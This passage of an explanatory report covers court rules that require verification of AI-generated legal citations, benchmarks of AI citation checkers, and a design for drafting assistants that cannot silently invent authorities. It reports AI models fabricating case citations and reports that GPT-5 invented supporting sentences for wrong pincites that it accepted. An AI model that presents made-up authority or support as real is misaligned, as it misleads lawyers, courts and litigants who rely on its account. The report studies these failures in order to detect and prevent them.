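The Eastern District of Texas at first applied its AI rule only to people without lawyers. Snell & Wilmer's *The Eastern District of Texas Announces Planned Amendment to AI-Related Local Rule* (2025) reports that the court extended it to "all litigants" from December 1, 2025, after seeing more filings with unchecked AI content. Lawyers had contributed to the problem, since Elrod's list of their false citations includes a case from that court in November 2024. The revised rule requires filers to verify AI-generated material. The neighboring Northern District, where Starr sits, requires lawyers to disclose generative AI use on the first page of a brief.

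Florida's Supreme Court adopted a statewide rule because lower courts had imposed different requirements, which it described as a "patchwork of differing disclosure and certification obligations" (Rabb, 2026, *Florida Supreme Court Posts New Rule on AI Hallucinations in Court Filings*). The court called the local orders reasonable but wanted a uniform approach. Since June 15, 2026, lawyers throughout the state have had to certify that the cases they cite exist and that they have referred to them accurately. Judges may penalize both lawyers and people representing themselves for citing invented cases.

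Connecticut's judges issued a statewide rule the same month. It requires lawyers and unrepresented litigants to independently verify AI-generated citations, legal authorities and evidence, and they may lose their case if they don't, according to Law360's *Connecticut Courts Require Verification Of AI Output In Filings*.

A committee that advises Pennsylvania's Supreme Court has proposed requiring filers to "thoroughly review" AI-generated content and certify that they have done so. Altoona Mirror's *State may require court filers to verify AI citations* (2026) reports that the review would cover summaries of legal principles as well as citations and quotations. Penalties would range from a reprimand to dismissal of the case. The public had until November 24, 2026, to comment, and the committee can now revise the proposal or send it to the justices for a vote.

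### The Tenth Circuit's rule

In November 2026 the Tenth Circuit, which had sanctioned Kusmin Amarsingh in February, became the first federal appeals court to adopt an AI rule. It published its revised rules on November 20, and they take effect on January 1, 2027, according to its *FRAP and Local Rules* page. The Ukrainian news site InternetUA reported in *У США юристів можуть зобов’язати перевіряти всі судові документи* (2026) that the court's clerk, Chris Wolpert, acknowledged that lawyers already had to check their filings but said the court kept receiving AI-generated material that nobody had checked.

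The Russian legal news agency РАПСИ reports in *Суд США утвердил правила использования ИИ в судебных документах* (2026) that lawyers and unrepresented litigants must certify that a person has confirmed that every authority exists, that the quotations and citations are accurate, and that the cited decisions support the arguments. This covers more than the citation clause in Wang's order, which requires only that the authorities exist. The difference matters because many false citations misstate what a real case decided.

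The court can fine the filer, start disciplinary proceedings or make the filer pay the opponent's costs, including legal fees. It can also strike the document, dismiss the appeal or uphold the lower court's decision. *10th Circuit addresses AI hallucinations with new human fact-check rule* (Henderson, 2026) lists another penalty, waiver of the affected issue, meaning the court treats the argument as abandoned.

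Waiver could be harsh on clients. In *Johnson v. Dunn*, real cases supported every point the fake ones were cited for, so waiver would have thrown out sound arguments because of a lawyer's carelessness. The Oklahoma Court of Criminal Appeals also lists waiver among its penalties, and the person who loses an argument there may be in prison. The Sixth Circuit was kinder to the client in *Farris* when it ordered that a new lawyer be appointed to write new briefs.

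The Tenth Circuit Bankruptcy Appellate Panel hears appeals in bankruptcy cases. Under its General Order No. 11 (2025), if AI appears to have made a document inaccurate, the panel will strike it and give the party 14 days to file a corrected one. The panel can still penalize the person who signed the first version.

### Whether newer rules have dropped disclosure

The dated rules give partial support to the idea that courts are replacing disclosure with verification.

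| Date | Court | Must filers say that they used AI? |
|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | Northern District of Texas (civil cases) | Yes, on the first page |
| September 2025 | Tenth Circuit Bankruptcy Appellate Panel | No |
| December 2025 | Eastern District of Texas | No |
| December 2025 | Judge Wang, Colorado | Yes, and also if they did not |
| June 2026 | Florida | Not in Rabb's account |
| June 2026 | Connecticut | Not in Law360's summary |
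| January 2027 | Tenth Circuit | Only indirectly, through the certificate |

The most recent rules in the table apply to a whole state or circuit and focus on whether citations are accurate. Individual judges and local courts still ask for disclosure. In Kansas, Shawnee County District Court's *DCR 3.125 Pleadings Using Generative Artificial Intelligence (AI)* requires a clearly marked notice on the first page and a check against "print reporters, traditional legal databases, or other reliable means". Since December 2023, Canada's Federal Court has required a declaration in documents that contain AI-generated content.

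Certifying citations can also disclose AI use. Henderson describes the Tenth Circuit's rule as one for filings that use AI. If only those filings need the certificate, a filer who signs it tells the court that they used AI, although they do not have to name the tool. Pennsylvania's proposal would have the same effect. Only a certificate required of every filer, like the one Rodriguez and Grossman suggested, avoids disclosure completely.

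None of these courts has explained at length why it chose verification. One reason is Florida's complaint about differing obligations. Another may be found in the bankruptcy panel's order, which holds parties responsible for their documents "regardless of whether generative artificial intelligence was used". If filers are equally responsible either way, the court has little need to know which tool they used.

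### Arguments for and against

Supporters of disclosure want judges and opponents to know which filings need extra checking. Disclosure would have helped Michael Wilner, the court-appointed special master in *Lacey*, who almost put false material from a brief into an order. But disclosure becomes less useful as more people use AI. If the rough estimate of one recorded incident per 75 federal cases with AI drafting is close, and everyone disclosed honestly, nearly all disclosures would come from cases with no recorded false citation.

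Disclosure may also cast suspicion on the wrong lawyers. A careful lawyer who complies with the standing order invites doubts about a brief that may be accurate. Careless lawyers may not have read the order, and dishonest ones can omit their use of AI, as Heather Hersh did in her first answer to the Fifth Circuit. If lawyers expect disclosure to count against them, some will avoid useful tools or use them without disclosing it.

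A certificate might remind filers to check their citations just before they file. This could especially help people without lawyers, many of whom do not know that a chatbot can invent a case. But signing a form can easily become routine. Peter LoDuca signed the first brief in *Mata* under penalty of perjury without looking up any of the cases it cited.

Certificates have a clearer advantage when a court has to establish fault. A signature under Rule 11 already certifies a reasonable inquiry, but lawyers can argue about what was reasonable. A certificate that a person looked up every case leaves less room for argument. A lawyer who signs one knowing that nobody did has lied to the court and breached the duty of candor, even if the lawyer believes all the cases are real. Carelessness alone does not breach that duty.

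Certification works only if the certificate is specific. Someone who certifies that they reviewed a document "for accuracy" can later say that they read it through and found nothing wrong. The Tenth Circuit's requirements, as РАПСИ describes them, leave less room for that excuse because they treat separately whether a case exists, whether a quotation is accurate, and whether an argument is supported.

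Opponents of these orders reply that a lawyer's ordinary signature is enough. *Rule 11 Is enough*, written by a lawyer in Law Week Colorado, asks why an AI draft should need a label when a junior colleague's draft does not. The partner edits and signs both, and no court has ever asked which sentences the junior wrote. This is a good argument against disclosure, because the signer is responsible in either case. It is less convincing as a claim that the drafts are equally risky, because a junior colleague has usually at least seen the cases cited. Courts may reasonably remind signers of that difference, but they could do so in a notice without requiring a signed certification.

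Courts also have difficulty defining generative AI. The Oklahoma Court of Criminal Appeals defines it as any AI that produces "content or data in response to a prompt or query". Read literally, this could include an ordinary search engine that puts an AI summary above its results. Santa Clara County Superior Court's *Rule 10 Artificial Intelligence* has a more detailed definition, several sentences long, which refers to content that is "not pre-programmed or explicitly retrieved but synthesized". Because legal research tools now both retrieve real opinions and write about them, the rule adds that a generative system may draw on outside databases.

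A filer can also break a disclosure rule without realizing it. The Washington lawyers who blamed Grammarly and ProWritingAid for an invented case thought they were using writing aids, so they might have certified in good faith that they had not used generative AI. A duty to check every citation would still have applied to them.

In November 2026, Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* reported that the federal judiciary's work on AI rules had also stalled over the burden on lawyers, the slow pace of rulemaking and the question of how to define AI. Officials were close to shelving a prominent proposal.

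Without a national rule, lawyers who practice in several courts must follow many local ones. A brief that satisfies the Eastern District of Texas may need a first-page notice in the Northern District, and a brief for Judge Wang needs a statement even if nobody used AI. Keeping track of these differences takes time that lawyers could spend reading the cases. Gabriel Fuentes, a federal magistrate judge in Chicago, withdrew his order because he had come to see it as unnecessary and slightly burdensome, according to Law360's tracker.

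### Evidence that the orders work

Nobody seems to have measured whether these orders reduce false citations. National Law Review's *Why AI Disclosure Rules Do Not Stop Hallucinated Citations, And What Could* (2026) argues that the mixture of orders and penalties has done little and that the country needs one rule with a stronger deterrent. False citations have continued, but there might have been more without the orders.

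A case before Wang shows how a certificate can fail. Nonnie Berg, who was suing United Airlines without a lawyer, had received several warnings about invented citations. In early 2026 she filed two motions, one of which had no AI certificate. In the other, she disclosed that she had used AI and said she had reviewed the document for "accuracy and completeness".

In *Berg v. United Airlines*, Wang found that the second motion cited two nonexistent cases. It also cited *Moore v. City of Del City* on when a court may excuse a missed deadline. *Moore* is real, but it is the Tenth Circuit decision that dismissed an appeal because of false citations, and it does not discuss that question. One of the invented cases had *Moore*'s Westlaw number. Berg also claimed that a local rule allowed extensions for people with disabilities, but the rule she cited is about recording devices in courthouses.

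The judge denied both motions and proposed requiring Berg to get permission for any new filing until the court had ruled on United's request to end the case without a trial. Wang would not permit a motion without an AI certificate. The requirement gave the court a simple reason to reject incomplete filings, but it had not made Berg's citations accurate. Berg may have believed that reading the draft counted as reviewing it, and a more exact certificate might have told her what to do. Someone without a legal database or legal training might still have struggled to comply.

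*Berg* is a single case, and when an order works, there is no false citation for a judge to write about. Researchers could learn more by comparing judges in the same courthouse. Federal trial courts commonly assign cases to judges at random, so judges with and without an AI order should receive similar cases. Checking the citations in a sample of filings from each group would show whether the orders reduce false citations.

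## How well software can check legal citations

A court that requires filers to certify their citations assumes that filers can check them. Software can look up most cases quickly and reliably, but it is less dependable at judging whether an opinion supports the claim it is cited for.

### Six checks

| Check | Data the software needs | Lookup or judgment |
|---|---|---|
| Does the volume and page lead to a case? | An index of citations | Lookup |
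| Does the name match? | The same index, with case names | Lookup that allows for abbreviations |
| Do the quoted words appear in the opinion? | The text of the opinion | Word search that allows for marked changes |
| Is the pincite right? | The text with the printed page numbers | Word search for a quotation, judgment for a paraphrase |
| Does the case support the claim? | The full opinion, with any dissent marked as such | Judgment |
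| Is it still good law? | Later decisions and statutes | Lookup for a warning, then judgment |

Free Law Project, the nonprofit that runs CourtListener, offers a free service for the first two checks. Its database had nearly ten million citations at launch (Free Law Project, 2024) and now has 18,119,492 (Free Law Project, *Citation Lookup and Verification API*). A user can submit about fifty pages of text at a time. A program called Eyecite picks out the citations, and the service either matches each one to an opinion or reports that it is invalid or ambiguous. Together, the two checks would have exposed *Varghese* in seconds.

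Even these lookups produce false alarms. The legal technology blog LawSites (2025) tested LawDroid's CiteCheck AI, a commercial tool that uses CourtListener, on a brief with some made-up citations. The tool flagged those citations but also rejected real cases because the brief abbreviated their names, as in "U.S. Dep't of Justice". Typing errors cause the same problem, so the Texas State Law Library's *Legal FAQs* recommends trying several searches.

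The last check depends on a citator, a service that tracks how later decisions have treated a case. Westlaw's citator, for example, produced the yellow flag on *Mata*. Westlaw and LexisNexis sell the main citators.

### A test with planted errors

Liu and colleagues built a benchmark, LePhantomCite, to measure how well AI systems perform the first five checks. They took 1,000 excerpts from federal appeal briefs filed between 2012 and 2021, before lawyers had ChatGPT, and planted errors in half of them. For example, they created misquotations by replacing one or two words with synonyms. They also added the 300 hand-checked, AI-written holdings from Dahl and colleagues' study, most of which were false. In all, 1,107 of the 4,499 citations contained an error.

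The researchers kept 390 of the 1,300 entries for testing. They ran each model as an agent that repeatedly chose its next action, such as looking up a citation in CourtListener, searching the web or reading part of an opinion. The table compares the agent that found the most errors with the one that had the smallest share of false alarms. Recall is the share of errors that a checker finds, and precision is the share of its warnings that are right.

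| | GPT-5 | Claude Code with Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Recall, all errors | 84.4% | 62.8% |
| Precision | 40.8% | 76.1% |
| Recall by type: | | |
| Non-existent citations | 100% | 93.5% |
| Mismatched names | 100% | 83.8% |
| Misquotations | 95.2% | 71.7% |
| Misrepresented content | 83.2% | 66.4% |
| Wrong pincites | 52.8% | 3.6% |

About six in ten of GPT-5's warnings were false alarms, compared with one in four of Claude Code's. A checker that flags everything doubtful will find more errors but also raise more false alarms. Claude Code scored 68.8% on F1, a common measure that weights precision and recall equally, and GPT-5 scored 55.0%. But a lawyer about to file a brief may reasonably prefer GPT-5, since a false alarm takes a few minutes to check and a missed error can lead to a sanction.

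Database access helped GPT-5 considerably, as the model found only 58.2% of the errors without search tools. GPT-5 was also slow, taking 15.3 steps on average and reaching its 30-step limit in 29.5% of the excerpts, even though they had a median of two citations. The longest brief the researchers collected had more than 1,000 citations.

The perfect score on non-existent citations is less impressive because the researchers placed these cases in series of law reports that do not exist, such as a fourth series of the *California Reporter*. A checker could reject them without looking them up. Chatbots often put an invented case in a real series, as ChatGPT did with *Varghese*. The planted name mismatches are closer to that error, and GPT-5 found all of them too.

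Liu and colleagues attribute the poor results on pincites to missing data. The official page numbers come from commercial publishers, and free copies of opinions often lack them. Of the opinions the agents retrieved, 19.9% had no page numbers or no usable text. Missing data is probably only part of the explanation, because GPT-5 found about half of the wrong pincites while Claude Code, using the same database, found almost none.

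### Cases missing from free databases

The test set included 132 genuine citations that were missing from CourtListener. Many were Westlaw or Lexis numbers, which the two companies assign to decisions in their own databases. Gemini 2.5 Flash flagged 65.9% of them as false, GPT-5 flagged 25.0% and Claude Code flagged 10.9%. Such citations are common in ordinary briefs, since about 10% of the 27,949 different citations that the researchers extracted from their collection were missing from CourtListener. In the LawSites trial, LawDroid's tool also gave real cases with only a Westlaw number the same "not found" message as made-up ones.

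The better agents searched other sources before deciding. When GPT-5 could not find *Walters v. Benedict College*, 2006 WL 644442, in CourtListener, it searched the web, found a federal court document that cited the case, and correctly accepted the citation. But an agent that counts any mention in a court document as confirmation could also accept *Varghese*, which is fake but appears in court documents.

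Claude Code instead searched for the case itself and did not verify the Westlaw number. The benchmark can't show how often this misses errors, because the researchers planted none in citations that CourtListener lacked. An agent that accepted all of these citations would have been right every time, though in real filings it would sometimes be wrong. One of the invented cases in *Berg v. United Airlines* had the Westlaw number of a real decision, and the surest way to discover this is to look up the number on Westlaw.

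American court opinions are in the public domain, but no single free collection contains them all. The federal courts' record system charges by the page, and a commercial service may charge up to $100 for one search. Canada has CanLII, a free database maintained by the Federation of Law Societies of Canada. It covers all Canadian courts and is generally complete for cases decided after 2001. An Ontario tribunal could therefore write in 2025 that checking whether a case cited by AI exists takes only "a simple search on CanLII", but few American judges could expect a person without a lawyer to check a case so easily.

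Free access has not ended false citations in Canada. Among the newest entries in Charlotin's database in May 2026, the ratio of Canadian to American cases was roughly in line with the two countries' populations. Six Canadian cases are too few for a firm comparison, but they suggest that many people don't check citations even when checking is free. Canadian litigants can easily look up a case on CanLII by hand, but the site blocks automated access, as Liu and colleagues note in a post for Princeton's technology policy center, so developers of open-source checkers cannot use it.

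### Whether the case supports the claim

Verma (2026), in *Is this Citation on Point?*, removed the problem of access by giving models the text they needed. Each of 14 model configurations received a passage from a real court opinion or brief, together with the cited page, and had to decide whether the page supported the passage. Verma made some of the citations wrong in one of three ways:

- replacing the cited case with an unrelated one, which the models detected 93% to 100% of the time
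- replacing it with another case cited nearby in the same document, which they detected 74% to 93% of the time
- keeping the case but changing the page, which they detected 37% to 61% of the time in court opinions and 52% to 83% in briefs

Complete page numbers would not fully solve the pincite problem, because these models missed some changed pincites even though they were given the right page. In one example, a court had quoted a decision about Donald Trump's casinos for the point that "statements must be analyzed in context". Verma changed the pincite from page 364 to page 371, which is about competition among casinos in Atlantic City. GPT-5 accepted the citation and supported it with a sentence that is not on the page. It invented support in this way for about two-thirds of the changed pages that it missed. A lawyer who reads the checker's explanation instead of the opinion could be misled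 by the invented support as well as by the citation.

An ordinary word search would have caught many of these errors. When GPT-5 accepted a wrong page for a passage with a quotation, the quoted words were absent from that page 92% of the time. Verma told the models to look for the quoted words and not to accept a page merely because it was on the same topic. The models then caught more of the wrong pages but also rejected more of the genuine citations.

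Models do better when they have the whole opinion and only need to decide whether any part of it supports a claim. Demir and Canbaz (2026), in *When Citations Mislead?*, tested seven models on 3,396 short claims about 85 decisions of New York's highest court. The opinion supported some of the claims, contradicted others and did not address the rest. The models classified 81% to 97% of them correctly. Gemini 3 Flash did best, but it also seems to have written the claims, which may have helped it.

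The seven models together accepted as supported only 4.3% of the claims that the cited opinion contradicted, but 15.4% of those it did not address. They sometimes relied on general knowledge of law instead of the opinion. For example, one opinion stated only that a driver had violated section 600(2)(a) of the traffic law. Most of the models accepted a claim that the case was about leaving the scene of an accident with injuries, which is what that section covers. Few lawyers would call that a false citation, but relying on general knowledge is dangerous when a claim is true in general and the cited court did not decide it. The hardest contradicted claims were those that attributed the majority's holding to a dissenting judge, or a dissenting judge's view to the majority.

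Demir and Canbaz suggest combining several models, because all seven models were wrong on only eight of the claims. But a simple majority vote would not have helped much, because at least four models were wrong on 158 claims, or 4.7%, while the best model alone was wrong on about 3%.

The models in these three studies are no longer the newest, and current ones may do better. But in Verma's test, GPT-5.4 found fewer of the wrong pages than the older GPT-5 unless it used extended reasoning.

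### False alarms when few citations are wrong

About a quarter of the citations in LePhantomCite were false. In most real briefs the share is much lower, which makes each warning less likely to be right. If *w* is the share of citations that are wrong, *r* the checker's recall and *f* the share of genuine citations that it flags, then

precision = *r* × *w* / (*r* × *w* + *f* × (1 − *w*))

Verma measured *r* and *f* separately, so those rates can be used to estimate what happens when errors are rare. On briefs, Claude Opus 4.6 found 54.0% of the wrong pages and flagged 5.4% of the genuine citations. GPT-5.4 with reasoning found 82.0% and flagged 14.4%. The table applies these rates to 1,000 citations, or 50 briefs with 20 citations each.

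| Model | Wrong citations | Errors found | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 250 | 135 | 41 | 77% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 20 | 11 | 53 | 17% |
| GPT-5.4 with reasoning | 250 | 205 | 108 | 65% |
| GPT-5.4 with reasoning | 20 | 16 | 141 | 10% |

When 2% of the citations are wrong, nine out of ten of GPT-5.4's warnings are false alarms. Even if the model found all 20 errors in 1,000 citations, only 12% of its warnings would be correct, because most would still be about the 980 genuine citations. Some of the warnings counted as false alarms may be justified, since Verma assumed that every original citation was sound, and lawyers made mistakes before AI too.

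A checker with 10% precision can still save a lawyer time. GPT-5.4 would flag about three citations in each 20-citation brief. If reading a case takes 20 minutes, the lawyer could check the flagged ones in about an hour, compared with almost seven hours for all 20. But GPT-5.4 would miss about four of the 20 errors in the 50 briefs, and Opus 4.6 would miss about nine, so a brief with no warnings could still contain errors. A warning gives a judge a reason to read the cited case but not to accuse whoever filed the brief, because about nine in ten flagged citations would be correct.

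### The right authority for the court and the date

A citation can pass the first five checks and still mislead. Taranukhin and Shwartz argue that tests of legal AI should measure whether an authority gives "legal warrant" for a claim. An authority does this only if it exists, supports the claim, applies in that court and to those facts, is in force on the date in question, and has the status the writer gives it. A dissent, for example, must not be presented as binding law.

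One of their examples is a question asked in 2026 about whether the "undue burden" test from *Planned Parenthood v. Casey* still governs constitutional challenges to abortion restrictions. An answer could cite *Casey* and describe the test accurately, but the Supreme Court overruled *Casey* in 2022. A citator would flag that the case was overruled, but it would miss the mistake in their example about the deadline to appeal in a case against a federal agency. The 30-day rule cited there is real and current but doesn't apply when the opponent is a federal agency, and a checker given only the sentence and the citation would lack the information about who the opponent was.

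Taranukhin and Shwartz describe a good test, but they have tried it only on 18 sample answers of their own and not yet on any AI system. They estimate that a first benchmark with 250 questions would take 125 to 250 hours of expert work, and they accept that their case would be weaker if the new measure rarely changed how a system was judged. Some may object that lawyers disagree about the law, but they argue that a benchmark can mark a question as unsettled and penalize a system that presents it as settled.

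The proposal matches what a careful lawyer does, but it is probably too demanding for routine screening of court filings. An invented case can't support an argument in any court on any date, so it makes sense to start with quick lookups that check whether the cited cases exist.

### Commercial checkers and courts

Lawyers can already choose among many products that check citations. In *Fighting Hallucinations*, a 2026 column in the ABA Journal, Black describes seven, priced from free to $19.99 or more per document. Some only check whether the cited cases exist, while others, according to their makers, also find misquotations and misrepresented holdings. Georgia Tech announced another tool in October (*Researchers Create Tool to Detect AI-Hallucinated Legal Citations*, 2026).

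Black gives no accuracy figures for any of them, and independent tests are scarce. The LawSites trial of LawDroid's tool is useful, but only one journalist ran it. Clearbrief's tool flags missing cases and gives a low score where a source may not support the writer's statement. The company told LawSites (2025) that the tool cannot introduce hallucinations because it does not use generative AI. It may be unable to make up a case, but its scores can still be wrong. If they are based on how similar two passages are, they could repeat the mistake Verma found, where a page is accepted as support because it is on the right topic.

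Liu and colleagues suggest that public agencies could use LePhantomCite to test products before buying them. Agencies could then rely on measurements instead of vendors' claims, though they would also need to know how many false alarms a product raises on ordinary briefs. Hicks (2026) points out in *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* that AI can also produce arguments that subtly hurt the client. No citation checker would catch such an argument if all its citations were accurate.

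No court appears to screen filings automatically for false citations yet. Liu and colleagues propose that courts try it at or before filing, and mention a related project in which Stanford and Los Angeles County use AI to look for defects in default judgments. An article in National Law Review proposes that filers submit the cases they cite so that software can review them on arrival. The software would have to compare these copies with a trusted database, because the lawyers in *Mata* submitted case texts that ChatGPT had written. Another article in the same publication proposes requiring a link from each citation to an authoritative source. This would be simpler and stop most invented cases, but people without a subscription would need a free source to link to, and a link does not show that the case supports the argument.

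Courts could limit the harm from false alarms by warning the filer before accepting the document. The filer could then correct the citation or supply a copy of a genuine case that the database lacks. This would especially help people without lawyers, who could learn that a case may not exist before an opponent or judge accuses them of inventing it.

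## Designing assistants that cannot silently invent authorities

Checking software usually examines a brief after someone has written it. Developers can also build the drafting assistant so that an invented case never looks like a real one. The assistant may fail to find an authority, but it must not present an unverified authority as verified.

This aim is narrower than "no hallucinations", so developers are more likely to achieve it. An assistant that meets it may still miss the best case, misread a case or find nothing. It may even suggest a case from the model's memory, as long as the user can see that nobody has located it yet.

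The assistant also has to show which checks it made. If the same green tick could mean either that a case exists or that it supports the argument, users would think the assistant had checked more than it had.

### How such an assistant could work

Suppose a lawyer asks for a brief. The assistant searches a database of court opinions and gives each opinion it fetches an identifier, such as D7, with numbered passages. The model reads the opinions and drafts the brief, writing only an identifier and passage number where a citation belongs. Ordinary software then fills in the case name, volume, page, court and year from the database's record. If the model writes D12 but the search never fetched a D12, the software has no record to use and leaves a marked gap.

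The model might generate a citation of its own despite its instructions. The software therefore also scans the draft for anything that looks like a citation, as Eyecite does for CourtListener's lookup service, and flags any citation the software did not insert. A case name that appears in a sentence without a full citation is harder for such a scan to recognize.

To quote an opinion, the model points to a passage and the software copies the words. If someone types the quotation instead, the software compares it with the opinion. In one of the misquotations that Liu and colleagues planted, "falls within those carve-outs" became "resides within those exclusions". A word-for-word comparison catches every change of this kind if the database has the right text. Claude Code missed more than a quarter of the planted misquotations. The software has to allow for brackets and ellipses, which lawyers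 use to mark changes. It should also display any omitted words, because omissions can change the court's meaning.

The software can take the pincite from the same passage. In 2024, a federal court in Ohio warned a lawyer that it would disregard case citations without pincites, according to Liu and colleagues. If the database's copy has no page numbers, the software should leave the pincite blank and mark the gap.

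The assistant then has to check its claims about what the cases decided. Taranukhin and Shwartz propose a "claim ledger", a list of every statement in the draft that could change what the reader does, such as one about a deadline or a right. The assistant links each claim to a source, checks whether the source supports it, and removes or narrows the claims that fail. The list includes claims without a citation, because a model that cannot invent a case can still write that "courts have long held" something.

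Lawyers will leave some unsupported claims in the draft while they look for a source, and the marks on those claims have to survive export. Highlighting and margin comments can disappear when someone pastes the text into another document, so the mark should be words in the sentence itself, such as "[NO SOURCE FOUND]". If the outline that K&L Gates received in *Lacey v. State Farm* had contained a bracketed warning, the firm's lawyers would have known that something needed checking.

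A person clears a mark by opening the source and recording what they found. If a model later rewrites the passage, the software repeats its checks and restores the mark, because false citations were added or quotations altered after several lawyers had finished their research.

The assistant also logs which copy of each opinion it used, the checks it ran, their results and the name of anyone who cleared a mark. Such a log might have settled which of three programs put an invented case into the Washington lawyers' brief. It would also help a filer complete a certificate like Judge Wang's, but it cannot show that the person who cleared a mark read the case.

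The labels should describe what the software or a person did:

| Label | What happened | What may still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No source found | The software searched and found no match | The case may be real but missing from the database |
| Case found | The name, volume and page match a real case | The case may not support the claim |
| Quotation matches | The words are in the opinion | They may come from a dissent or mean something else in context |
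| Model found support | A second model compared the claim with the opinion | The model may be wrong, or a later court may have overruled the case |
| Cleared by a person | Someone recorded that they had checked the source | They may not have read it carefully |

### An invented citation and a misrepresented case

One of the false citations in Liu and colleagues' experiment with ChatGPT models was *In re Grand Jury Subpoenas*, 995 F.2d 348 (2d Cir. 1993). The volume and page belong to *Malcolm v. National Gypsum Co.* If a model in the assistant described above recalled this citation from memory, it would have no identifier for it, so the software would not print a citation. If the model typed out the citation anyway, the scan would find it, look up the volume and page, and get a different case name. The lawyer would receive a draft with a visible gap instead of a convincing false citation.

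The misrepresented case is *Blackwell v. Eskin*, the real Pennsylvania decision that a lawyer cited on a point of defamation law it does not discuss. A search could find the case and give it an identifier, and the software would then print a correct citation. The lawyer did not quote the opinion on this point, so there would be no quotation to compare, and only the support check could catch the error. GPT-5 found 83% of the misrepresented content in Liu and colleagues' test, so a checker like it would miss about one in six such errors. The assistant might therefore label *Blackwell* "Case found" and "Model found support", and only a person who read the opinion would learn that the labels together were misleading.

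This design could turn some invented cases into misrepresented ones. A model that cannot invent a case to support a point may attach the identifier of the most similar real case, even if that case does not support the point. This is still an improvement, because the reader can open the real case and see the mistake, but developers cannot judge the design only by counting nonexistent cases.

### When to leave the gap

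An assistant that must cite only what it has fetched also needs to abstain when none of it fits. With the right holding removed, the six text-writing models in Demir's test still picked another one in 38% to 86% of the questions. These were mostly cheap models on low reasoning settings, so the best current models may abstain more reliably.

Demir also tested four "decision models", which are built on language models but give each option a probability instead of writing text. TypeSafe released the first of them, Jev, in September 2026. Jev was the most cautious model in the test, but it also made no choice in 26% of the questions where the right holding was on the list.

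| Model | Picked a holding when none was right | Abstained when one was right | Wrong holdings in the whole test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jev (decision model) | 30% | 26% | 18% |
| pplx-decider (decision model) | 57% | 2% | 26% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 38% | 4% | 19% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 86% | 2% | 48% |

The last column, calculated from Demir's figures, also counts the times a model chose the wrong holding although the right one was available. By that measure, Jev made only about 30 fewer wrong choices than Gemini in 5,314 questions, and it abstained needlessly about 800 more times. That tradeoff is worthwhile only if a wrong citation does more than twenty times as much harm as a needless review.

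Combining two models worked much better. Demir accepted Gemini's answer only when pplx-decider chose the same option, and he or she sent the other questions to a person. On the test questions set aside for this comparison, wrong citations fell from 18.4% to 9.4% of questions, and needless reviews rose from 3.0% to 12.7%. The share of correct answers hardly changed. This is worthwhile if a wrong citation is even slightly worse than a needless review.

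How confident should an assistant be before it offers a citation? Let *p* be the chance that the citation is right. Suppose a review by a person costs 1 and a wrong citation costs *k*. Offering the citation has an expected cost of *k* × (1 − *p*), while abstaining costs 1, because someone has to do the review. The assistant should therefore offer the citation only when

*k* × (1 − *p*) < 1, which means *p* > 1 − 1/*k*

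If a wrong citation is ten times as costly as a review, the assistant should be at least 90% confident.

This rule penalizes every review, including those that prevent an error, whereas Demir's scoring penalizes only needless ones. The expected penalty for abstaining is then about *p* instead of 1, and the threshold becomes roughly *k*/(*k* + 1), or 91% when *k* is 10. The two thresholds differ substantially only when *k* is small. If a wrong citation is only as bad as a review, the assistant never abstains under the first rule but abstains below 50% under the second.

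Demir knew of no measurement of *k* for legal research, but *Lacey* provides a rough estimate. The two law firms paid about $31,100 over about nine wrong citations, or about $3,500 each. Reading a case for 20 minutes at $400 an hour costs $133, so *k* would be about 26 and the threshold about 96%. A filer who expects to escape notice would put *k* lower, because an undetected error costs them nothing. But the opponent can still lose the case because of that error, so developers should not set the threshold by the filer's costs alone.

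A threshold only works if the model's confidence is calibrated, meaning that answers given with 90% confidence are right about 90% of the time. In a pilot with 1,000 questions, Demir asked GPT-6 Luna to state its confidence. When it picked an answer to a question that had no right answer, its confidence averaged 91%, so many of these wrong picks would pass a 90% threshold. Requiring 90% still reduced the wrong picks considerably, so the stated confidence was somewhat informative. But developers would have to find a suitable cutoff by testing the model on questions with known answers, rather than taking it from the formula.

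Even a well-calibrated threshold is too weak to protect a whole brief. If an assistant offered 20 citations, each with an independent 96% chance of being right, the chance of at least one error would be 56%. The assistant can use the threshold to choose which citations to offer, but someone still has to read the cases.

The assistant also has better options than offering a citation or refusing to answer. Taranukhin and Shwartz want it to give the part of an answer that its sources support, ask for missing facts and correct false premises. If a user asks about an appeal deadline, for example, the assistant could explain how to file the appeal but not give a date until it knows which court it is and when the time began to run.

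### Honest requests and dishonest ones

Protecting an honest user from false answers requires checks on what the assistant produces, and these have to run every time because the user does not know when they are needed. Screening requests is not enough. Developers can train a model to refuse a user who asks for a fake case to put before a judge, but this would not have helped Steven Schwartz, who asked ChatGPT for real cases.

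Refusals also depend on guessing what the user wants. A law teacher may need an invented case for a classroom exercise, and a dishonest lawyer can claim to be a law teacher. With the design above, the assistant could write the case for either, but would mark it as having no source. The lawyer could delete the mark or type the fake case by hand, so built-in checks cannot stop deliberate fraud, but they can leave evidence of it, since the log would record the assistant's warning.

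### Developers' written rules

OpenAI publishes the rules for its models in the Model Spec. In the October 2025 version, OpenAI (2025) told its models that, by default, they should not mislead people, either by making "intentionally untrue statements" or by withholding important information. It allowed a model to make up government statistics for a satirical article, on the grounds that invention is not lying when the user has no reason to expect the truth. The same reasoning would allow the law teacher's fictional case but not an invented case in a brief, where the user expects real law.

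The rule against lying is an awkward fit for most false citations, because it is hard to say that a model predicting a plausible page number intends to deceive. OpenAI's 2025 guideline on uncertainty fits them better. It ranked the possible answers from best to worst:

1. a confident right answer
2. a hedged right answer
3. no answer
4. a hedged wrong answer
5. a confident wrong answer

This is the opposite of the scoring that Kalai and colleagues criticized, in which a wrong answer is penalized no more than a blank one. One of OpenAI's examples concerned hashes, which are strings of characters that a program computes from a text. The hash of "hello" appears widely online, so a model may give it from memory. Asked for the hash of "gremlin", the model should admit that it is not sure and recommend a tool that can compute it. A wrong hash broke the guideline even if the model prefaced it with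 "I believe". The volume and page number of an obscure case are much like the hash of "gremlin", and the right tool for finding them is a legal database.

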